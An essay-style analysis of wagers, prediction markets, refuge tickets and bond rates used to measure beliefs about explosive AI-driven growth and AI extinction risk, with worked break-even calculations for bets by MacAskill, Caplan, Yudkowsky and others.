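Adjusting the payment for inflation protects the winner from rising prices but doesn't account for how rich he may have become. Suppose a boom raises his real income from $50,000 to $500,000. An inflation-adjusted prize of $1,000 still buys as much as before, but it falls from 2% of his yearly income to 0.2%. If his well-being rises with the logarithm of his income, so that the same percentage increase always adds the same amount, each dollar now does him a tenth as much good and *v* is 0.1. If it rises with the square root of his income, the benefit of a dollar falls more slowly and *v* is about 0.32.

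Price indexes also average prices that could move in opposite directions. Suppose an index gives half its weight to manufactured goods and half to services that people want from other humans. If automation cuts the price of the goods by 90% and the price of the services doubles, the index rises by only 5%. An index-linked prize of $1,000 becomes $1,050, which buys more than ten times as many goods as before but only about half as many services. The prize's value to the winner would depend on which of these he wanted to buy.

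In 2023, Caplan tried a different adjustment in *Explosive Growth Bet*, his bet against Matthew Barnett, who thinks AI could greatly speed up economic growth. Barnett wins if gross world product, the total output of the world economy, exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. The loser pays what his stake would be worth if invested in the S&P 500 in July 2023, with Caplan staking $2,000 and Barnett $500. Caplan explained that an unadjusted $2,000 would be trivial by 2043 if Barnett was right. Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders, for $4,000 against $1,000 in an index fund.

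Suppose that, after inflation, the shares rise tenfold in a boom and double otherwise. Barnett would stand to win $20,000 or lose $1,000. Those are odds of 20 to 1 in dollars, but if each dollar is worth only a fifth as much to him in the boom, they are equivalent to the original 4 to 1. Caplan can also make sure he can pay by buying and holding $2,000 of the index. But the adjustment works only if shares rise in the boom, and Trammell and Patel note that share prices could fall even while dividends grew, because faster growth may push up interest rates.

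### The odds in the 2026 growth bet

MacAskill's bet with Moll and Ho adjusts only for inflation. His side, which includes Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, gets $4 for each dollar staked if US output per person passes its previous peak by 15% within a year. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* gives the implied probability as 20%, which assumes that a dollar is worth the same in either case. If a dollar won is worth *v* times a dollar lost, someone on MacAskill's side breaks even when

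*p* × 4*v* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 1/(1 + 4*v*)

The following table uses the logarithmic scale, on which a winner with twice the income gets half as much good from each dollar.

| Winner's real income, compared with a world of slow growth | *v* | Chance of explosive growth needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 2 | 11% |
| The same | 1 | 20% |
| Twice as high | 0.5 | 33% |
| Ten times as high | 0.1 | 71% |

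Someone who puts the chance at 50% and expects to be ten times as rich should therefore turn down odds that look very generous. Moll's side of the bet looks better for the same reason. If Moll also became ten times as rich, losing $40,000 would hurt him only as much as losing $4,000 would in a slow-growing economy. He could offer 40 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and both men would again break even at 20%.

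The probability in the table is conditional on people surviving to settle the bet. If AI killed everyone before growth reached 15%, no money would change hands, so someone who expects fast growth but also fears extinction should exclude those outcomes before comparing their estimate with the table.

Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, described the bet as a genuine disagreement and said he would side with Moll. He did not discuss the value of the winnings. Their value matters less to this bet than the bottom row of the table suggests, because MacAskill's side wins as soon as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes data for a qualifying quarter, and the boom may have barely begun by then.

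Suppose output per person grows by 3% in 2027, 6% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 15% in 2030, leaving it 38% higher than at the start. With steady growth of 2% a year, it would be 15% higher by the end of 2033, when MacAskill's side would otherwise lose. If the winner's income rises in line with output, *v* is 1.15/1.38, or about 0.83, and the break-even probability is 23%. If he were paid only at the end of 2033, after three more years of growth at 30%, *v* would be about 0.38 and the break-even probability would be 40%.

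An even more sudden boom would make little difference to this. If output started doubling every year, it would rise by 19% in the first three months, and that quarter alone would pass the test. People would be only 19% richer on average by then, though they would keep getting richer while statisticians compiled the figures.

Comparing output with its previous peak excludes one case in which a winner might have welcomed the money. If output fell 10% in a recession and then grew 15%, it would be only 3.5% above that peak, and Moll's side would still win. The bettors also agreed to count only humans in the population. Otherwise, output per person could appear to fall during a boom if official statistics began counting AI systems as people.

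An early payment keeps *v* near 1 only for someone whose income follows the national average. Investors may anticipate the boom, so a believer with his savings in AI companies could be ten times as rich before the boom appears in the official figures. A believer who has lost his job and owns no shares may need the money more than when he made the bet.

### Winnings that go to charity

If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity. The other four bettors would receive cash. For MacAskill, *v* therefore depends on how much good a donation can do in a boom, regardless of his own wealth.

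In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 Forethought podcast episode, MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the case for saving most charitable money for a period of very rapid AI progress, when it could do more good. Charities now struggle to find enough good staff, but AI workers could remove that limit, and donors who adapted quickly might find bargains that larger institutions were too slow to notice. If a dollar given during that period did twice as much good as one given in a slow-growing economy, MacAskill would need only an 11% chance of explosive growth to break even.

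Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replied that other donors would have more money too. In her example, someone who gives $1 billion this year provides half of all the relevant funding. If he waits until it has grown to $10 billion, donors who now hold AI shares may be giving $1 trillion a year, and his share falls to 1%. The objection is stronger against the bet, because its $40,000 rises only with consumer prices. MacAskill and Davidson think investors could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100, so by their estimate MacAskill would do better to buy AI shares with any money he meant to give away later. He could also bet, since he doesn't have to put up his $10,000 in advance, but the shares may have fallen by the time he owes it.

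Zvi Mowshowitz was blunter in a passage that a reader quoted under the reply. He thought money would be "vastly less impactful" after an intelligence explosion, because people would be dead, would already have lost control, or would be winning and have plenty of funding. Carol N traced the disagreement to MacAskill's view that some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so donors could still do a lot of good after the extinction risk had passed. Even if MacAskill is right about that, *v* need not be high for his own winnings. The podcast's summary concedes that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and $40,000 is a small donation by the standards of this debate.

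Grilo and Kokotajlo had a similar argument about a proposed bet on when superintelligent AI would arrive. Grilo's rule for donors was that an extra dollar should do equal good in every year. He extended it to futures with and without superintelligence, so a winner who planned to donate would not care when he was paid. Kokotajlo answered that charitable giving is nowhere near that efficient. He expected people to have made most of the important decisions about AI safety, for better or worse, before anyone agreed that superintelligence existed. Grilo offered to move the bet's date to compensate, but no date would help someone who thinks his winnings will arrive too late to do any good.

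A bet on growth may avoid this difficulty if growth speeds up before AI becomes superintelligent, but nobody knows whether it will. If AI researchers inside a company built a superintelligence in secret, the important decisions could be made before national output rose.

### A bet on feast or famine

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if real gross world product in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays Caplan $1,000. Karnofsky suspects that AI will transform the economy but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. If a dollar were worth the same in every outcome, he would break even with a 17% chance of winning.

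The chance Karnofsky needs to break even depends on which extreme he expects. Suppose the world economy would otherwise grow by 3% a year, reaching 1.8 times its 2024 size by 2044, with the same population in each case. After a feast, people would be about 2.2 times as rich as otherwise, so *v* is about 0.45. After a famine, they would be about 0.28 times as rich, so *v* is about 3.6. To break even, Karnofsky would need to put the chance of a feast at 31% if he expected only a feast, or the chance of a famine at 5% if he expected only a famine. If he thought the two equally likely, he would need to put their combined chance at 9%.

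A payment after a famine is therefore a kind of insurance, but it may not pay out when he needs it most. No payment is due if either man dies before the bet is decided. If output halved because half of humanity had died, and the two men's chances of survival were independent, there would be a one in four chance that both were alive. The survivors would on average be about as rich as people were in 2024, so *v* would be 1.8 instead of 3.6. Multiplying 1.8 by one quarter gives 0.45, which brings the break-even probability for a pure famine back up to 31%.

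The test for a feast depends on the size of the economy, so in a boom it can pay out much later than a test of yearly growth. At 15% a year, output takes almost ten years to quadruple, whereas MacAskill's side would win after the first year. Karnofsky could also win without most people getting richer, because Caplan promised to count goods that AI systems produce for their own purposes, even in outer space and even if no human ever buys them. If such production quadrupled world output while human incomes grew at their usual pace, *v* would still be about 1.

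### Paying the believer in growth first

Prepayment helps a believer in fast growth because he gets the money while he still has ordinary uses for it. Moll could pay MacAskill's charity $40,000 immediately, and MacAskill could promise to repay $50,000 in real terms in early 2034 if no boom had come. MacAskill's side would then be $40,000 ahead after a boom and $10,000 behind otherwise, which, ignoring interest, are the same stakes as in their actual bet. The break-even probability of a boom is 20% whatever a dollar is worth afterward, as long as the charity spends the money before the boom. At a real interest rate of 5% a year, the repayment would have to be about $72,000 to give Moll the same advantage.

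Moll might still refuse, because he would have a use for his other investments after a boom, but not after extinction. If shares rose tenfold, he would lose the $400,000 that his $40,000 could have become. If he were also ten times as rich, that would hurt no more than losing $40,000 does now, but it would hurt much more if he had lost his salary and needed the shares to live on. He would also have to trust MacAskill for more than seven years. For Ho, the advance would be $200,000.

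Grilo is willing to pay first, on a smaller scale. When he reposted economist Benjamin Jones's review of a report on AI and explosive growth, he said he remained open to bets of up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or their supposed consequences. A reader named Ryan suggested that Grilo send him $50,000 immediately and get back $75,000 if AI could not do the job of a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031. Ryan wanted a test that would resolve while people could still intervene. Grilo replied that the timing of the result hardly mattered financially, since Ryan would already have the money.

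But they did not agree on the interest rate. Ryan had calculated his repayment by adding a fifth to the advance and then interest at 4.5% a year for five and a half years, which comes to slightly more than $75,000. Grilo expected shares to return about 10% a year, and at that rate the repayment would be about $101,000. The advance was also too large a part of his savings. He agreed that AI would automate much of software engineering by 2031 and doubted only that explosive growth would follow, so the proposed test did not address what they disagreed about.

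Grilo also asked whether Ryan expected much higher unemployment in 2027. Grilo himself put the chance of a US rate above 8% at less than one in three; the rate in 2024 was 4%. For a believer who lives on a salary, an ordinary bet on unemployment would be better than a bet on growth, because he would collect when he was most likely to have lost his job.

A prepaid bet on the end of the world raises the question of whether the pessimist should have to repay after a very good outcome. In 2007, Yudkowsky said he would want such a contract to cancel the debt after a "Friendly intelligence explosion", even if markets survived. In that scenario, AI becomes vastly more capable and uses its abilities for people's benefit. A reader asked why he would worry about repaying a loan in such a world.

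If money has become almost useless, a clause cancelling the debt after a good transformation makes little difference to either side. When a dollar does a twentieth of the good it does now, cancelling a $200 debt is worth about as much to the debtor as $10 is today. But if capital matters as much as before, the clause takes something valuable from the creditor. Suppose both sides see a 10% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a good transformation before the due date. The creditor then has a 90% chance of repayment without the clause and a 70% chance with it. To be as well off on average, he would have to raise the repayment multiple from 2 to about 2.6. Yudkowsky left the clause out of his 2017 bet with Caplan, so if AI makes everyone rich by 2030 and leaves them in their biological bodies, he will still owe Caplan $200 plus inflation.

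## What other designs have been proposed?

Under the 2017 bet, Yudkowsky will also owe Caplan $200 if nobody has built a superintelligent AI by 2030, even if somebody builds one in 2031 and it kills everyone. A pessimist can therefore be right about the danger and still lose because he was wrong about the date. Yudkowsky's 2008 bet, in which he received $10 and may one day owe $1,000, mostly avoids this problem.

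### Owing nothing until the AI exists

In the comments under Yudkowsky's *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), a reader called Unknown predicted that someone other than Yudkowsky would design a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to "Friendliness", Yudkowsky's term for making an AI reliably good for people, and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky asked whether Unknown expected money to be worth anything then. If so, he was willing to take $10 in advance and pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if Unknown turned out to be right. Unknown sent the $10 with a way to prove their identity when claiming the money, and asked Yudkowsky to confirm that it had arrived so that he couldn't deny it 20 or 30 years later.

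The table compares what the pessimist owes in this bet and in the 2017 one. The last column adds a variant in which he returns the advance if nobody builds the AI by an agreed date.

| | 2017 bet | 2008 bet | Variant with a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence by the deadline | double the advance | nothing yet (there is no deadline) | the advance |
| Superintelligence, and the world survives | double the advance | 100 times the advance | *m* times the advance |
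| Superintelligence, and the world ends | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Let *s* be the chance that somebody builds such an AI, and *e* the chance that it ends the world if they do. Ignoring the time value of money, Yudkowsky breaks even on the 2008 bet when 1,000 × *s* × (1 − *e*) = 10. If he is sure that the AI will be built eventually, *e* must be 99%. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that it will ever be built, *e* must be 98%. The date matters only because he would rather pay later. If he discounts future money at 5% a year and expects the AI in 20 years, the break-even *e* falls from 99% to about 97%.

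The 2017 bet, by contrast, is a bad one for someone who is 99% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone but sees only a 20% chance of it arriving by 2030. He puts the chance of the world ending by then at about 20%, far below the 50% he needs for the bet to be worth taking.

With the refund, the pessimist would break even when (1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *e*)*m* = 1, which simplifies to *e* = 1 − 1/*m*, so *s* would no longer matter. Two people who disagreed about whether superintelligence was possible could then bet on its danger alone. But the optimist would have to trust the pessimist to return the advance as well as to pay if he lost.

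The 2008 bet is more likely to fail over its wording. Other readers asked how long the world had to last and what would count as the AI. Unknown chose a week, because Yudkowsky seemed to think an AI could take over the world in that time, and said the AI had to be clearly more intelligent than any human. Nobody worked out how Unknown could prove that the designers had ignored Friendliness. A commenter called entirelyuseless, who claimed to have paid the $10, replied to Caplan's 2017 announcement and described the trigger as "nonaligned" AI. LessWrong's registry keeps the original wording. If an AI company built a superintelligence that ignored human wishes but left everyone alive, Yudkowsky would owe $1,000 under the 2017 wording and perhaps nothing under the original, because AI companies now employ people to work on safety.

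### Bets on warning signs

Most alternatives to prepayment are bets on events that people will survive. Grilo (2025) describes one such bet in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*. If US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organisation that Manheim chooses. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to one that Grilo chooses. Nobody pays until January 2028, and Manheim expects to break even if he puts the chance of such high unemployment at one in three.

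The bet does not isolate beliefs about AI well, because Manheim also had other reasons to take it. He expected AI to advance quickly, but he was also pessimistic about the Trump administration's economic policy and thought a recession increasingly likely. Suppose he saw a 30% chance of very fast AI progress, with a 60% chance of unemployment above 8% if it happened and a 20% chance otherwise. His overall estimate would be 32%, almost the same as if he had ignored AI and seen a one in three chance of a deep recession. Thomas Kwa, a commenter who also worries about AI, would have taken Grilo's side. He thought robots would not be good enough by 2027 to stop displaced workers from finding other jobs, especially if AI made the economy boom.

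Manheim called the bet close to fair and said he had made it mainly to put his views on record. Another reader, Dan Keys, objected that other people learn more from bets when both sides insist on terms they consider very profitable. Kwa agreed and thought Manheim should have received odds of at least 3 to 1, which would have lowered his break-even probability to 25%. Manheim also called the bet a useful hedge, since the money would be worth more to him if he was right. But his winnings go to an organisation, so they protect him only if he would otherwise have given that organisation his own money.

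The essayist Freddie deBoer, who doubts that AI will transform the economy soon, offered Scott Alexander a broader wager in February 2026. According to *zeshen's Shortform*, deBoer wins only if the American economy still looks normal by several measures on February 14, 2029. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%, no occupational category may have lost half its jobs, and real output must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. Labour force participation and productivity growth must also stay within set limits. The thresholds are loose because stricter ones could lose deBoer the bet without any contribution from AI. The pandemic, for example, pushed US unemployment to nearly 15% in April 2020.

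DeBoer still wins only if every condition holds. With five independent conditions, each 90% likely to hold, he would win only 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% in *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a question on Manifold, where users bet on predictions with play money called mana. zeshen would have taken deBoer's side on every condition except the one about occupations, because some occupational categories are small enough to lose half their jobs easily.

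A warning sign can also fail to appear. Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* covers a catastrophe that kills more than 400 million people within three months. A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, pointed out that in most such cases AI would kill everyone. The market therefore captures only the narrower and less likely case in which AI kills half a billion people and Manifold can still settle bets. Someone who expects AI to seem harmless until it suddenly kills everyone should bet against nearly all warning signs, as an optimist would.

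Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, tried instead to estimate the risk of extinction from the risk of smaller AI disasters. The sizes of plagues and wars roughly follow a power law, in which events become rarer by a fixed factor each time their size grows by a given factor. If AI disasters became ten times rarer with each hundredfold rise in the death toll, one that killed 8.3 billion people would be a hundred times rarer than one that killed 830,000, and a market could price the smaller one. This may work for accidents, but there is no reason to expect the same pattern from an AI that was trying to kill everyone.

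### Betting that governments will act

Lermen proposed that, instead of making prepaid bets, pessimists bet on laws and treaties that would keep people alive longer, such as a US moratorium on building data centres before 2030. On a prediction market, a YES share pays $1 if the event happens and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. Suppose YES shares cost 20 cents each and a pessimist buys $100 worth. If the moratorium passes, he collects $500 and has time to spend it. If it fails, he loses $100 that he expected to have little time to enjoy. The exchange takes both sides' stakes at the start, so neither has to trust the other to pay.

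Suppose a dollar is worth *w* times as much to the pessimist if the moratorium passes as it is if the moratorium fails. At a price of 20 cents, he breaks even when his probability of a moratorium is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8*w*). This is 20% if *w* is 1, 11% if *w* is 2 and about 5% if *w* is 5. Lermen saw this as an advantage for the pessimist, who can accept terms that other traders would reject. But an observer who sees him buy at 20 cents can't tell whether he expects the law to pass or expects to be dead if it doesn't.

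A reader replied that *w* might not rise steadily with better policy, because money is worth most when policies are decent but incomplete, or have narrowly failed. Extra money makes little difference once excellent policies have ended the danger, and it can't help if governments do almost nothing. The reader couldn't tell whether better policy would currently raise or lower *w*. A pessimist might therefore want to be paid if the moratorium failed by a few votes. The reader meant money for reducing the risk, whereas Lermen meant money to spend on oneself. For personal spending, Lermen's ordering holds unless AI makes everyone so rich that extra money hardly matters.

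It is less clear who would bet against the pessimist. Lermen thought accelerationists who hoped to soon own galaxies had a reason to bet on NO, but people who didn't expect powerful AI had no particular reason to prefer either side. He added that the pessimist could trade with anyone who had a view on whether the law would pass.

Another reader objected that a pessimist who buys YES creates a $100 bounty for anyone who can block the law, and ties up money he could have given to the campaign for it. He also gains a personal incentive to get the law passed, since at 20 cents a share he would make a profit of $400. These sums hardly matter for a national law. But if many pessimists followed the advice, they would push up the price and make protective laws look more likely than they were, misleading anyone who used the market as a forecast.

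### Shares that no one can cash

Some people trade on extinction directly. Manifold's market *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* resolves to NO if at least one biological human is alive on January 1, 2030. A YES share is worthless if everyone is dead, though one commenter noted that YES holders could collect if everyone had uploaded their mind into a computer and Manifold was still running.

A living trader can still profit from YES by selling it. Someone who buys at 10 and sells at 15 a month later, after a frightening AI release, gains 5 even if no catastrophe occurs. The buyer at 15 must then find another buyer to make a profit. The price therefore depends on how traders expect other traders to feel. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called such markets "mana-weighted polls", in which people with more play money get more votes.

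Traders correct each other only weakly on the extinction question, as one comparison shows. A user named jack noticed that its price was lower than that of a question about AI wiping out humanity, even though extinction by AI is only one kind of extinction. Suppose YES cost 5 on the broad question and 10 on the narrow one, with the same deadline. In an ordinary market, a trader could buy YES on the broad question for 5 and NO on the narrow one for 90, and be certain of getting back at least 100 for the 95 spent. Traders would do this until the gap closed. With extinction, only the NO share can earn a trader anything, because it pays 100 if people survive and nobody can collect on either share if they don't. Nobody has a financial reason to hold the underpriced YES share to the end, so the gap can last.

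NO holders can collect, but they may have to wait decades. *Markets by James Dillard* shows a price of 14% in June 2026 for AI wiping out humanity before 2100, with 814 traders. A NO share bought for 86 pays 100 in about 73 years, a return of 0.2% a year. A trader who wanted 4% a year would not buy NO until YES had risen to about 94, even if he was certain that humanity would survive. A rational buyer who meant to hold YES to the end would pay nothing for it, so the two would never trade.

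The same effect appears in a real-money market on the return of Jesus Christ. According to IBTimes UK's *Jesus Christ's Second Coming* (2026), the Polymarket price of a return during 2025 stayed above 3% for much of the year. People who bet on NO around Easter earned about 5.5% a year before fees, more than Treasury bills paid. To earn that over the roughly eight months to the end of December, they must have bought NO at about 96.3 cents, which puts YES at 3.7 cents. The price would have been the same if every trader had put the chance of the Second Coming at zero but wanted 5.5% a year for tying up money. In January 2026, YES on the new contract for that year cost about 2 cents, so a NO buyer could expect only about 2% by December.

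Manifold has tried to remove the cost of waiting by offering automatic, interest-free loans against bets. Traders who get their mana back as a loan can hold NO for decades without giving up other trades, so the price no longer has to include interest. The loans also give a pessimist a kind of advance. If he knew the world would end before 2030, he could borrow, bet on anything due after 2030, and never repay. But he can't buy a holiday with mana, so the advance mainly lets him make more bets.

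Another approach is to cancel the question early. Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060* is about what will have saved people if they survive. Its creator planned to reverse every trade after about a week, return all the mana, and then settle the question properly in 2060. Traders' mana would not be tied up until then, and they could not keep a quick profit from reselling. If someone ran an extinction question in two versions, one cancelled early, the difference in price would show roughly how much waiting and resale mattered. YES holders would still have no way to collect, so neither price would be a reliable estimate of the risk.

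In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) describe a share for claims that people can prove false but never prove true. A share in the claim that Bob is immortal, for example, pays $1 immediately, and its owner must return the dollar if Bob dies. Human extinction by 2030 is the same kind of claim, since survivors can prove it false and nobody can confirm it. A pessimist who bought this share for 50 cents would be 50 cents ahead today and would owe $1 in 2030 if anyone was alive, which makes it a prepaid bet with a repayment multiple of 2. At a price of *x* dollars, the multiple is 1/(1 − *x*), and the break-even probability is *x*, ignoring the time value of money. The market would therefore produce a usable price for extinction, provided its operator could enforce repayment by thousands of pessimists.

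### Predicting other people's predictions

Some designs bet on what people will later think about the end of the world, which can be settled before it happens. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox suggests betting on how people will bet closer to the event, assuming they will know more by then. A similar Manifold market, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, pays according to whether the typical expert in the next large survey of AI researchers puts the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 5%. Traders gave this a 69% chance. Kendiukhov has opened markets on whether Yudkowsky will ever claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year.

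Kwa offered Grilo a cleverer version about nuclear war. He would stake $2 against Grilo's $98 that Grilo would at some point raise his estimate of extinction by nuclear war by a factor of 50. The odds assume that a person with consistent beliefs has a current estimate equal to the average of the estimates he expects to hold later. If Grilo's estimate is *x* and he sees a chance *c* that it will reach 50*x*, then *c* × 50*x* can't be more than *x*, so *c* is at most 2%, the chance at which Kwa breaks even. Grilo therefore can't expect to lose by his own estimates, while Kwa gains if Grilo has been overconfident. The bet tests whether Grilo's low estimate is stable, and it can pay out while everyone is alive. But Grilo can decide the result, since only he knows what he believes, which may be why Kwa would risk no more than $2.

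In 2021 Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If the groups can't confer, the best way to predict that answer may be to work through the question carefully. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used the method for questions that nobody could settle for decades. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%.

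Reciprocal scoring rewards knowledge of other people's beliefs. A participant who thinks extinction is 30% likely but knows that superforecasters usually say 1% gets the best score by predicting 1% for them. Participants in the tournament also gave their own estimates, but an organiser can't reward those for accuracy until 2100, and then only if humanity has survived. If both groups make the same mistake about the risk, they can all score well even though their estimates are wrong.

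Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that supplies its own answer. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast, and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. A 5% chance of closing gives about 20 forecasts on average. The last forecast, *r*, then stands in for the truth. Someone who moved the forecast from *a* to *b* earns

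*r* × ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*))

If a forecaster raises the forecast from 10% to 20% and the last forecast is 30%, she earns about 0.13 points. If the last forecast is 5%, she loses about 0.08. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so people can't make money by all giving the same answer. The last few people get a flat fee because too few others come after them to check their work.

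A forecaster might exaggerate so that the last forecaster copies her. Srinivasan and colleagues show that exaggerating doesn't benefit her if enough people with independent evidence forecast after her. Their upper limit on her influence is multiplied by (1 − δ) for each of these people, where δ reflects how informative the weakest evidence is. If δ is 0.1, the limit falls by 88% after 20 people and by 99% after 44.

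The proof assumes that everyone is rational, started from the same beliefs, and has evidence that is independent of everyone else's given the true answer. These are strong assumptions to make about forecasts of extinction. People who fear AI often start from very different beliefs from people who don't, and many on each side have read the same few essays, so their evidence is not independent. Srinivasan and colleagues also report that methods that score people against each other, including reciprocal scoring, have been tested only a few times, with mixed results.

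### Tickets to a shelter

Hanson (2008) prefers to trade something that becomes more valuable as the end approaches. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a refuge in a mine with years of food and power, 50 trained survivors and technicians, and places for 30 amateurs. A ticket entitles its holder to an amateur place for a particular period. If traders begin to fear a disaster during that period, the ticket's price will rise, and its holder can profit by reselling it before anything happens. If the disaster comes, the ticket may save the holder's life. He expects ticket sales to cover only part of the cost, and others to subsidise the refuge for the information it produces and the improved chance of human survival.

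Ticket prices would also rise and fall with interest rates and people's wealth. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson proposed pairing each refuge with an equally plain resort that offered no protection, and watching how many resort tickets a refuge ticket cost. Let *V* be the value of the stay itself, *h* the chance of a disaster that only people in the refuge survive, and *S* the value of surviving it. The ratio of the prices is then roughly

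(*V* + *hS*)/*V* = 1 + *hS*/*V*

If a stay is worth $100, buyers value survival at $1 million, and a refuge ticket costs three resort tickets, *h* is 0.02%. If they value survival at $10 million, the same ratio gives 0.002%. One reader raised a version of this problem, arguing that the price would reflect many things besides the chance of the world ending.

Comparing two ratios avoids having to know *S*. Hanson wanted to sell some tickets valid only if a government adopted a certain policy, such as a plan to cool the climate artificially, and others valid only if it didn't. If a refuge ticket costs as much as three resort tickets with the policy and two without it, the extra paid for protection is two resort tickets instead of one, which suggests that traders think the policy doubles the risk. This works as long as the policy doesn't also change the value of surviving.

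At the 2008 conference, Hanson described markets as an invitation to find bias, correct it and "walk away with money", according to Reason's report, *The Strangelove Solution to Human Extinction Prevention*. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* grants that refuge tickets may solve the problem of collecting winnings but doubts that markets can do much to correct beliefs about extinction. If the real risk is 1% a year, a trader who thinks it is 10% will overpay for tickets every year and gradually lose money. One who thinks it is zero can sell tickets at a profit and has an 82% chance of going 20 years without being proved wrong. The market would therefore drive out traders who overestimate the risk long before those who underestimate it.

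The refuge must also let ticket holders in. A reader of Hanson's first post expected the people in power to confiscate the tickets as soon as war looked likely. Hanson later answered that prices would still be informative if the tickets had a substantial chance of being honoured. Prices would mislead policymakers only if that chance depended on the policy they were judging. A military build-up, for example, could make both war and the seizure of shelters more likely. Traders might then pay less for refuge tickets even as the danger grew.

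Fox pointed out that the tickets measure only the risk of disasters that a shelter can protect against and that leave the holder time to reach it. An AI that hunted down every human would also find the people in the mine. If traders became certain of such an attack, *h* would be zero and a refuge ticket would cost the same as a resort ticket, just as it would if they thought the world was perfectly safe.

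## Do market interest rates show a fear of the end?

Someone who buys a thirty-year government bond is in the same position as the optimist in a prepaid bet, because they hand over money now and are repaid with interest if the world still exists. Optimists have advanced about $16,000 in the four published bets, while private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds in early 2023.

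In *AGI and the EMH*, a forum post from January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the bond market to judge how seriously investors took advanced AI. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect everything publicly known.) They argued that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich, and noted that rates were low. A high rate would be hard to interpret because, as Hanson had pointed out, it could come from fear or impatience. But both raise the rate, so when the rate is low, it seems that neither can be strong.

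### Why extinction and riches both raise rates

Someone who expects to be dead in ten years has little reason to save, and someone who expects to be rich by then would rather spend more now, while he is poorer. In both cases, people save less and try to borrow more, and rates rise until enough of them are willing to lend. Chow and colleagues imagine a person who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects the same income as this year. At an interest rate of zero, he can borrow $10 and repay $5 on average. The rate would have to reach 100% before he stopped wanting to borrow.

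The interest rate for the whole economy depends on how people choose between saving and spending, so the chance of the world ending does not cancel out the way it does in a choice between two loans.

The standard equation for the real rate *r* is

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *g*/*σ*

Here *ρ* is impatience, *h* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, and *σ* is people's willingness to shift consumption over time. When *σ* is low, people want to spend about the same amount every year. If they expect to be richer later, they try hard to borrow against that income, so growth raises the interest rate a lot. The academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow and colleagues, 2023), counts the risk of extinction as part of impatience, but separating the two makes their effects easier to compare.

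In their example, impatience is 1% and *σ* is 1. If nobody fears extinction and growth rises from 2% to 30% a year, the real rate rises from 3% to 31%. If growth instead stays at 2% but people see a 5% chance each year that humanity will die out, the rate is 1% + 5% + 2%, or 8%. (This is approximate, since a lender who would accept 3% in a safe world needs 1.03/0.95 − 1, or 8.4%, to do as well on average.) The table repeats the calculation for other values of *σ*, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2.

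| | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no risk of extinction | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2% growth, 5% yearly risk of extinction | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| 30% growth, no risk of extinction | 61% | 31% | 16% |

The risk of extinction adds five points whatever *σ* is, but the effect of growth depends heavily on *σ*. Even someone who saw a rate of 8% and knew that *σ* was 1 couldn't tell whether investors feared extinction or expected 7% growth.

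### Rates in 2022 and 2026

The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4%. A buyer who held it to maturity would get back only about 30% of the money in real terms, a repayment multiple of 0.3.

Chow and colleagues estimated what interest rates would have been if investors had expected transformative AI. They used forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated when computers would match the power of the human brain. Her forecasts give a 2% chance of transformative AI each year at first, rising to 4%. Chow and colleagues assumed that such an AI would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. Their model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would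 have added 13 percentage points to the rate, and a 50% chance by 2032 would have added 6.5. Even 2.8% was well above the actual rate, so they relied on the differences between the model's rates instead of their levels. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years.

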